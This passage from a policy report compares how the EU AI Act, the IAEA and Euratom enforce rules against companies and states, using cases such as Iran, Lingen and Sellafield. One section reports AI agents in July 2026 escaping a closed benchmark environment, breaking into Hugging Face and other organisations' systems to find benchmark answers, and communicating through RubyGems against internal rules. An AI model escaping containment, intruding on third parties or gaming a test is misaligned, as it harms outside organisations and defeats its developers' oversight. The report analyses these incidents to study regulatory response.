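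If the answers are inadequate, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can demand access through the interface that customers use, or deeper access, including to the source code. This is the only step at which the regulator does not rely on the company's account.

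It is uncertain whether the AI Office can do this work well. It had about 140 staff before the powers took effect, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

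Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer can be fined for ignoring one. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Act sets no such condition for withdrawal, a much harsher measure, though a court would still ask whether it was proportionate. A developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

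These orders concern the EU market, so withdrawal has no effect on a model that the developer has not released. If a company has published a model for anyone to download, a recall will not reach the copies people already have.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties, giving false or incomplete answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. It must hear the developer first, and the developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

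### Where national governments come in

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build with models, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Office instead supervises systems whose model and product come from the same company, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a German authority supervises a German recruitment tool built on OpenAI's model. If the German authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to get it. The heaviest part of the national authorities' job has not yet begun, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built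 into regulated products.

The AI Office depends on national governments when a company resists an inspection. For AI products under its own supervision, the Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people, but the Commission has no police. If a company in Dublin locked inspectors out, Irish police would have to force entry, as national police already do for the Commission in cartel cases. For the models themselves, the Act relies on documents and remote access. This suits the AI Office because most of the models it has to check are in American laboratories, where EU officials could not force entry.

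Collecting a fine also depends on national procedure, under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A national authority checks only that the Commission's decision is authentic, not whether the company deserved the fine, and attaches an order for its enforcement. The Commission can then use that country's courts and bailiffs under the ordinary rules for collecting debts. Only the Court of Justice can suspend collection, and national courts can hear only complaints about improper collection.

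In the EU, the body that makes a finding also decides what to do about it, which removes one of the four steps in the earlier deterrence example. Each step had a 60 percent chance of success, so q was about 0.13. With three steps, q rises to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. If the other numbers stay the same, the firm expects to lose 173 million on a violation that earns it 100 million.

#### A firm with few assets in the EU

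National bailiffs can collect a fine only if they can find assets to seize. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries and many European customers, so the Commission could probably collect from them. A developer with no office, bank account or paying customers in the EU could ignore the fine. American courts would not help, because they traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, a rule the US Supreme Court stated in 1825. The Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative mainly handles paperwork and is not responsible for paying the fine.

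Fines from European regulators did not stop the American facial recognition company Clearview AI. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no establishment in the EU and denied that European law applied to it. The campaign group noyb then filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria in 2025.

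The Commission's main power over such a company is its ability to restrict access to the EU market. If a developer makes 20 percent of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover equals about 55 days of its EU sales. A withdrawal order that lasts longer than that costs the developer more in lost sales than the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and to hurt more, according to Help Net Security. But if the developer makes only 1 percent of its sales in the EU, the same fine equals three years of EU sales, and it makes business sense to leave without paying.

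Foreign AI developers have responded differently to Italy's privacy regulator. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no EU office but wanted Italian customers, so within about a day it switched ChatGPT off in Italy until it had made changes. In January 2025 the regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered a block, but blocking a foreign service requires the cooperation of app stores and internet providers. The Commission may get the same answer from Chinese companies. Virkkunen said in October that several had also received binding requests for information, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

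### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test was supposed to run without internet access. On 9 July the agents found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied the test machines with software packages, and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to find the benchmark's answers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders and found that other customers' models and datasets were unaffected. According to ECO, two OpenAI models had generated more than 700 agents.

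After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, but Claude had internet access because an outside testing company, Irregular, had set up the environment wrongly, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains. Claude got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

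On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a serious-incident report on the Hugging Face attack. It later emerged that OpenAI's models had used RubyGems to communicate before the attack, although the company's internal rules forbade it. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident.

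| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the Hugging Face attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI's agents get online | 0 |
| 31 July | Commission officials say both companies have briefed them | 22 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 24 |
| Week of 24 August | The AI Office sends its first information requests | 46 |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | 92 |
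| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents | 120 |
| 24 November | The Commission has both companies' replies | 138 |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing them | 150 |

Accounts disagree about the date of the August requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers that deal with the AI Office, gives the date as Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which fits Virkkunen's account. The Mondaq briefing gives 29 August, which can't be right because the press had reported the requests three days earlier.

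In its August requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about copyright and training data (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen did not publicly name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients until October.

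*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) then reported that the AI Office was investigating the two companies. According to a summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Office was investigating in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had only asked questions and had not opened formal proceedings.

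The AI Office sent a second, more pointed round of questions in November. Bloomberg dates it to October, but Virkkunen said in Lisbon that it had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. The scientific panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. These are the obvious first questions after such an incident, but the Commission took four months to ask them formally. It had talked to the companies in the meantime, and Virkkunen explained that it had received individual reports but still had no overall picture.

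### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

All these incidents happened during tests, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is "in real world conditions". Several legal experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the July break-ins. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's report.

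They have a good textual case. The Act describes real-world testing as a temporary trial that a developer plans in order to collect data outside a laboratory. OpenAI instead planned a closed test, and its agents escaped from it. They also have a policy argument. Legislators exempted research so that developers could experiment without a regulator watching, and a company cannot plan its compliance if an accident can change whether the law applies.

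The Commission reads the Act differently. One of its officials said that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply when a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official and expects this reading to cause the first court battles over the Act. (Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, but its founders are French and it has a large office in Paris.)

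On the official's reading, the Act starts to apply when the agents escape, so the developer must report the escape and repair the damage. But the carelessness that let the agents out came before the Act applied, and the Commission would have to fix this weakness in the reading before it could fine anyone for poor containment. OpenAI told the Commission about Hugging Face, so on this reading there would be little left to punish it for.

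People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would let the Commission act against the carelessness itself. Its best support is Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would be pointless if nothing a developer did before release could matter. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies only to models on the market, and that "development" there means how a company built a model it now sells.

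Much may depend on which models were involved, which the Commission has asked about. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it would not protect a test by OpenAI or Anthropic of a model that European customers could already buy. The companies' case is much stronger if the agents ran only on unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the Commission.

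A company could also argue that no fine existed on 9 July. The duties applied in July, but the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, and EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Commission can avoid this problem by concentrating on what the companies did afterwards, such as whether they updated their risk assessments, told the AI Office about incidents they discovered later, and answered its questions truthfully. False answers are the easiest of these to punish, because a company must answer a formal request correctly whatever the Act says about testing.

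The Court of Justice will settle the question only if the Commission takes a decision and a company challenges it, which could take years. Until then, the uncertainty weakens the EU's control over models before release, when they are most dangerous. An unreleased model may be more capable than anything on the market and, as in OpenAI's test of the Medicare agent, may run with fewer safeguards. The Commission can't withdraw a model that isn't on the market, and it is unclear whether it can fine the developer.

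### No formal case yet

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December. By then the Commission had not found a breach, ordered any changes or imposed a fine.

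There are better reasons for this delay than for the Australian one. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 24 days, the law is unclear, and the companies were cooperating. Losing a formal case in court would also damage the Commission's authority in later ones. Still, 150 days without an order is as long as the entire process took in the hypothetical example at the start of this report, where the problem was the minister's 120 days of hesitation. The EU's process does not depend on a minister, but the Commission can also hesitate.

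One reason the Commission might hold back from acting against American firms is pressure from the United States, which has no vote in the EU but can retaliate against decisions it opposes. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined the social network X, his administration barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country. The Commission has not always given way. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, and in September Google changed how it displays search results, as etailment reported.

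The arrangement deals better with conflicts of interest inside the EU. France may want to protect Mistral, an AI developer based there, but the Commission has one member from each of the 27 states, and they are barred from taking instructions from their governments. A French minister can lobby against an order to Mistral but cannot veto it.

Nobody can easily force the Commission to act, however. Under the articles on its powers, it "may" use them, and there is no deadline. A national authority can ask it to step in, and member states or the European Parliament can sue it for failing to act, but a court is unlikely to find that the Commission had to use a power it was free not to use. Other governments looking into the incidents do not have to wait for the Commission. According to Virkkunen, several US states have already opened investigations.

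## Nuclear inspection: the IAEA and Euratom

The European Commission had powers over nuclear companies decades before it had any over AI developers. Under the 1957 treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), Commission inspectors check that operators of civil nuclear plants use uranium and plutonium for the purposes they have declared, and the Commission can punish operators that break the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also founded in 1957 and the namesake of proposals for an "IAEA for AI", counts the same fuel at many of these plants. Its findings go to governments, while the Commission can act against the company itself.

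### How the IAEA checks a plant

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The members that made this promise must also accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA makes safeguards agreements with states, so a private company that produces reactor fuel owes its safeguards duties to its own government.

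The operator measures every batch of material that enters or leaves each part of the plant. A national office, known as the state system of accounting and control, collects the operators' records and reports changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. About once a year the operator also stops work and counts everything, which allows a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

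Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 250. It should have 550. If the count is 546, then 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. This doesn't prove theft, because scales have errors and material sticks to pipes. A large plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could have an error of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate.

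IAEA inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, weigh items, send samples to a laboratory, and check the seals and cameras they left on the last visit. If the numbers don't match, they ask for an explanation, and the usual answer is a clerical or measurement error. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The IAEA wrote it after the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq that routine inspections had missed.

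This can work well when the problem lies with an operator and the government wants it fixed. In the mid-1990s the IAEA pressed Japan about some 70 kilograms of plutonium stuck in the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai. The operator, a state corporation, spent about two years dismantling equipment to recover most of it. Nobody imposed a penalty, and nobody outside Japan could have forced the operator to recover the plutonium.

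### A deadline for detection

The IAEA plans its inspections around two measures, "significant quantity" and "conversion time". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for waste. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the estimates and the corresponding detection goals.

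| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are cautious. As quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the bomb. The IAEA accepts longer detection times in countries where it is satisfied that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

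Even so, the detection goal for the most dangerous material is longer than the conversion time. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have a bomb core about three weeks before the next one. For spent fuel the two figures are about equal, so if detection took the full three months, even a state working at the slowest estimated speed would finish its bomb at about the time inspectors raised the alarm.

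The goals also cover only the first of the six steps from a violation to its correction, and the IAEA has no target for how long the other five should take. The standard safeguards agreement aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection" but does not specify what a state risks once inspectors detect it. The system therefore carefully defines p in the deterrence formula but leaves q undefined.

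### From an inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out what happens after a suspected violation. The inspectors report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board votes that the state has failed to comply, it must call on the state to correct the violation "forthwith" and report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not do so within "a reasonable time", the Board can cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of materials supplied through the agency. The IAEA can also suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and doing so takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto.

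On paper, most of the process for referring a case to the Security Council is automatic, since the Statute uses "shall" at each step, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out. In practice, much depends on the formal finding of non-compliance, which *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* places between the Director General's report and the duty to inform the Council. If a majority of the Board prefers not to make a finding, the duty never arises. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium without declaring it. The Board's chair expressed serious concern, but the Board made no finding.

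By mid-2022 the Board had found only six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. North Korea's case shows that a finding can lead to little action. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993, and the Council asked it to comply. The Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

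### Iran from 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors had not known about Natanz. The construction itself did not breach Iran's agreement with the IAEA, which at the time required Iran to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Over the following year, inspectors found that Iran had breached the agreement by importing uranium without reporting it and using some of it in secret enrichment experiments.

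The Director General reported most of this in November 2003. The Board deplored it but did not call it non-compliance, because France, Germany and Britain had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and did not want to lose the deal. Iran restarted part of its programme in August 2005, and the next month the Board found it non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but left the report to the Security Council for a later meeting. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), a report for the US Congress, sets out the legal basis for each step.

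| Date | Event | Days from the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2002 | Opposition group exposes Natanz and Arak | 1,137 before |
| 24 September 2005 | Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 0 |
| 4 February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 133 after |
| 23 December 2006 | Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 455 after |

Sanctions on Iran came fifteen months after the finding and four years and four months after the exposure. In April 2006, between the referral and the sanctions, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent, the level used in power reactors.

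The delay before the finding is easier to defend than the one after it. Iran held back on enrichment for most of the time from late 2003 to August 2005, and the threat of a referral was one of the few bargaining tools the Europeans had. This fits Chayes and Chayes's account of compliance through negotiation. But the threat worked only while Iran thought the other governments might carry it out, and the Board's two years of hesitation must have made that seem less likely.

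The UN Security Council's eventual sanctions reached companies, requiring all states to freeze the assets of listed organisations that included Iranian suppliers to the nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. But they did not stop the programme. Iran kept adding centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) until it reached an agreement with six major powers in 2015, by which time the United States and the EU had added much heavier restrictions on its oil and banks.

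### Iran since June 2025

The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing its limits. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, mainly because Iran had never properly explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The IAEA had been asking about the traces since 2019. As in 2005, the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

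Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States joined in nine days later. But the attack had nothing to do with the Statute. Israel had prepared it for months and did not seek UN approval. The bombing also wrecked the monitoring. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing started, enough for around ten weapons if enriched somewhat further. Inspectors have since been unable to establish what happened to it.

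When the UN Security Council endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, it added a procedure known as "snapback". Any state in the agreement could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no permanent member could protect Iran from sanctions on its own. France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025, and six old resolutions applied again a month later. Kitsell (2025) reported this to the IAEA Board in *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, on behalf of those three countries and the United States.

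Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran 108 days after the Board's finding, compared with 455 days the first time, and the procedure itself took only about 30 of those days. It was the only part of the Iranian case with a deadline for enforcement, and it worked because governments had agreed on the consequence ten years earlier. However, it depended on a deal that Iran had accepted in return for sanctions relief, and it was due to expire in October 2025. Russia and China, two of the largest economies, also refused to recognise the result or apply the sanctions, which makes the sanctions much weaker than the Security Council vote suggests.

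Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told its Board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had missed (IAEA, 2025). By September 2026 Iran had stopped most of these visits. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says that Iran was still admitting inspectors to the Bushehr power station, at Russia's insistence. The Gleaner's *World News September 10 2026* (2026) reported that Iran had given inspectors no access to the bombed sites since the strikes. By then Iran was more than six months into a new war with the United States.

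Grossi told the Board on 7 September 2026 that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" over a year earlier, meaning that inspectors could no longer trace the uranium from their last count to its present location. Uranium enriched to 60 percent falls under the one-month goal, so inspectors had by then missed that goal almost fifteen times over.

On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). This was 454 days after the finding, almost exactly as long as the Council had taken to reach sanctions in 2006. The Council learned little from the resolution, since Grossi had already been sending his reports on Iran to both the Board and the Council, including the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The resolution does not oblige the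 Council to act. Russia, China and Niger voted against it, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported, and Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

These intervals may not show how long it would take to act against a company. Iran's enrichment plants belong to a government agency, so the violator was a state with an army, and no home state had authority over it. The 455 days are how long governments took to agree on punishing another government. A government that wanted to correct a company on its own territory could act much faster, as Japan did. Iran is a better guide to what would happen if a government backed an AI developer's violation or ran the project itself.

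### Euratom's inspectors and sanctions

Euratom's accounting also starts with an operator weighing fuel. But the operator sends the figures straight to the Commission, and under Article 79 of the Euratom Treaty it only has to tell its own government that it has done so. For the IAEA's purposes, the Commission then acts as the national office. The agreement behind this, cited in a European Commission (2005) regulation on safeguards, took effect in 1977 and was partly a compromise. The Euratom countries without nuclear weapons did not want to replace their own inspectors with the IAEA's, so they accepted both.

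IAEA and Euratom inspectors sometimes arrive together. A Commission inspector accompanied the IAEA when it first used its new right to short-notice visits in the EU, in Helsinki in December 2004, according to the European Commission's *Summary of the activities carried out during 2004 and 2005* (2006). The Commission's officials also had instructions to make sure that the IAEA respected the rights of the operator and the host country, and that both respected the IAEA's rights.

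Under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, Commission inspectors have access at all times to every place, record and person connected with the nuclear material. If someone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. Once either order is issued, national authorities must ensure that the inspectors get access.

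For a breach by an operator, Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions, in order of severity, as listed in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016):

- a warning;
- the loss of benefits such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator whom the Commission and the home state choose together;
- the removal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

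The last of these sanctions is less drastic in law than it sounds, because Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil plants, and operators have only the right to use them. The sanctions do not include fines. Member states must ensure that the sanctions are enforced and that the offender corrects the breach. If the state itself committed the breach, or must act to fix it, Article 82 lets the Commission set a deadline and take the state to court for missing it. Any other member state concerned can also sue.

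| | IAEA | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports to | Its government, which reports to the IAEA | The Commission |
| Who makes the finding | A board of 35 governments | The Commission |
| Who faces the penalty | The state | The operator, or the state if it fails to act |
| Time limits | For detection only | Three days for a court order on access; the Commission sets deadlines for states |
| If the state does nothing | The Security Council may act | The Commission or another member state can sue |

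The Commission can punish firms directly only for breaches of the Euratom Treaty's safeguards chapter, under Article 83. For other breaches of the treaty, Article 145 requires it to ask the firm's home state to punish the firm, according to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. Euratom's members therefore kept direct punishment for safeguards, the subject they worried about most.

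### Advanced Nuclear Fuels, 1990

Advanced Nuclear Fuels made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany, and regularly received uranium from its parent company in Richland, Washington state. On 8 May 1990 workers at Lingen left a pallet with three full boxes outside near the empty containers and forgot about it. Three days later another employee, who was loading 72 empty containers for Richland, saw the radioactivity labels on the pallet, assumed they were out of date, and replaced them with labels reading "empty". About 147 kilograms of enriched uranium fuel went by lorry to Luxembourg and then by cargo plane to Seattle. Staff in Richland found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990).

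Lingen told the Commission the next day. The Commission accepted that this was an accident. The shipment held about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, a small amount by weapons standards, since the IAEA treats 75 kilograms as significant. The Commission still decided that a warning was not enough, because the company had failed to declare an export and its own records had not shown that anything was missing. On 1 August it ordered that the company be placed under administration for four months.

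The administrators had to rewrite the plant's rules for tracking material and make sure staff followed them. On safeguards matters, they could read any document, enter any office and give any instruction to managers or workers. The company kept control of the rest of its business. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) records that Germany had to agree on the names and did so by letter on 15 August, the Commission's deadline. Three administrators took over on 21 August.

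That was 97 days after the company confessed. The German authorities were faster. Officials from Lower Saxony's environment ministry visited the plant on 29 May, 13 days after the company's report to the Commission, and ordered tighter security, which the company says it introduced at once. The Commission took longer partly because it gave the company a hearing and wanted a more lasting fix, including a computer system to track the material. But if a second pallet had been about to leave in June, the regional ministry would have been the one to stop it.

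The company then challenged the decision in court, which exposed a weakness in Article 83. An appeal against a Euratom sanction automatically suspends it, whereas appeals under EU law usually have no such effect. The company sued on 6 October, the Commission asked the Court in November to restore the sanction, and the Court did so on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators were due to leave. The sanction therefore had no legal force for 62 of its 122 days. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) records that the company had told the judges it did not oppose the administrators finishing their work, so little time was lost. A company that did oppose them could have used the same rule to remove them for half their term.

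The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (1993) considered whether the Commission could impose a sanction after the infringement had ended, and whether this sanction was proportionate. The company argued that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead, and pointed out that it had tightened its own procedures. The Court noted that the company had taken more than 350 earlier deliveries from Richland without such a mistake, but ruled against it, two years after the administrators had left.

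The case went well for the Commission because the firm reported itself within a day, the government consented, and the repair cost little.

### The pond at Sellafield

None of that was true at Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England where British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a company owned by the British government, stored and reprocessed spent fuel. Building B30 there is an open-air pond that went into service in 1959–60 (Hansard, 2004). Algae clouded the water, some of the fuel had corroded, and radiation limited each person's work there to less than an hour a day. Inspectors could not see or measure what was in the pond. BNFL estimated that it held 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, or more than 160 significant quantities, with about 400 kilograms of the plutonium in sludge on the floor.

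The Commission had no trouble detecting the problem. Greenpeace's *B30 Main Points*, a summary of the Commission's papers by a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says that the Commission had told BNFL after every inspection since 1986 that it could draw no satisfactory conclusion. BNFL produced several informal plans and carried out none of them.

On 30 March 2004, after 18 years, the Commission used Article 82 to order the British government to submit a plan. The European Commission's *Nuclear safeguards* (2004) gives the deadline as 1 June. The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines* reported a British spokesman as saying that there was hardly any chance of the country handing plutonium to terrorists or rogue states, and that the government would not rush into a plan that might be unsafe. The safety concern was fair, because stirring up corroded fuel to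 count it could hurt people, while leaving it alone mainly made the nuclear material accounts less accurate.

According to the journalist David Hopkins, Britain sent a plan, but the responsible authorities had not approved it and it gave no details on licences or funding for the work. On 3 September the Commission referred the matter to the Court of Justice. The energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complained that she had raised it in 2000 and seen "no real action" since. The dispute was still open thirteen months after the referral, Ireland's environment minister told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas 2005). The Commission was still monitoring progress in 2007, according to its *Summary of Commission activities carried out in 2007* (2008).

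The operator began emptying the pond in 2015, eleven years after the directive, and Sellafield Ltd (2026), which now runs the site, describes the work as still in progress. The Commission deserves little credit for the start, because Britain's own safety regulator had issued an improvement notice over the pond in 2001 and gave the permission that allowed the sludge removal to begin.

It is hard to see which sanction would have helped. The harshest available is the removal of nuclear material, but nobody could remove the material in B30. Administrators put in charge of the site would have faced the same problem. The site needed money, engineers and specially built machinery, and that need is the sort of obstacle that the management school of treaty scholars has in mind. Yet BNFL and its owner had let the pond deteriorate for decades, and two decades of inspection reports had not changed their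 priorities. The Commission's real failure was probably waiting until 2004, long after the cheap solutions had gone.

A second dispute at the same site ended better. In February 2006 the Commission gave the operator a formal warning under Article 83 for poor accounting and late reports, including at its THORP reprocessing plant. Nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium had been unaccounted for at Sellafield a year earlier, but the journalist Goska Romanowicz reported that this did not directly prompt the warning. The Commission did not find that any material had gone missing. It gave the operator four months to make repairs and another six to show that they worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*.

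The operator sued on 27 April, which suspended the warning after 71 days. The two sides then paused the lawsuit and met regularly to agree on improvements. The Commission checked the results on site and withdrew the warning in August 2009, according to its Polish summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010). The process took three and a half years instead of ten months, but the firm made the changes and an independent body verified them. Under the IAEA's system, a dispute over a company's bookkeeping would have stayed with the British government, which owned the company.

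### Why states accepted Euratom

Governments that guard their sovereignty over nuclear technology let an outside body send inspectors into plants, and even managers into a company, partly because of what they received in return. In 1957 Euratom's six founding countries (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) were short of uranium, expertise and capital. Euratom offered them a common supply of fuel, research money and a partnership with the United States, which would not have shared enriched uranium without a credible promise that nobody would misuse it. The countries had to accept inspection to get started in the industry.

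The governments' fear of each other also mattered. The war had ended twelve years earlier, and France in particular wanted to know what German companies were doing with uranium. West Germany preferred rules that applied to everyone over special controls on Germans. A strong inspectorate appealed to governments in this position because it would also inspect their neighbours.

The founders also exempted what they cared about most, their military material. The Commission checks that material goes to the use its owner has declared, but Article 84 excludes material intended for defence. France could therefore sign the treaty while preparing the bomb it tested in 1960. The Court confirmed the exemption in 2005 when it rejected the Commission's complaint about a British naval reactor in London. It ruled that military installations fall outside the treaty altogether, according to the summary in InforMEA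 (2005), a UN-backed database of environmental law. A similar exemption would be a serious concession for AI, where the same model can serve a business and an army.

Governments also kept some control over the sanctions. They help choose the administrators, the four-month limit applies to every case, and an appeal suspends the sanction. These conditions made the power easier to grant but slower to use. The six founding states also had very little to lose in 1957, when they had a few research reactors and no firm with a large nuclear business. Frontier developers are already among the most valuable companies in the world, so a government that ceded control over them now would give up far more than West Germany did.

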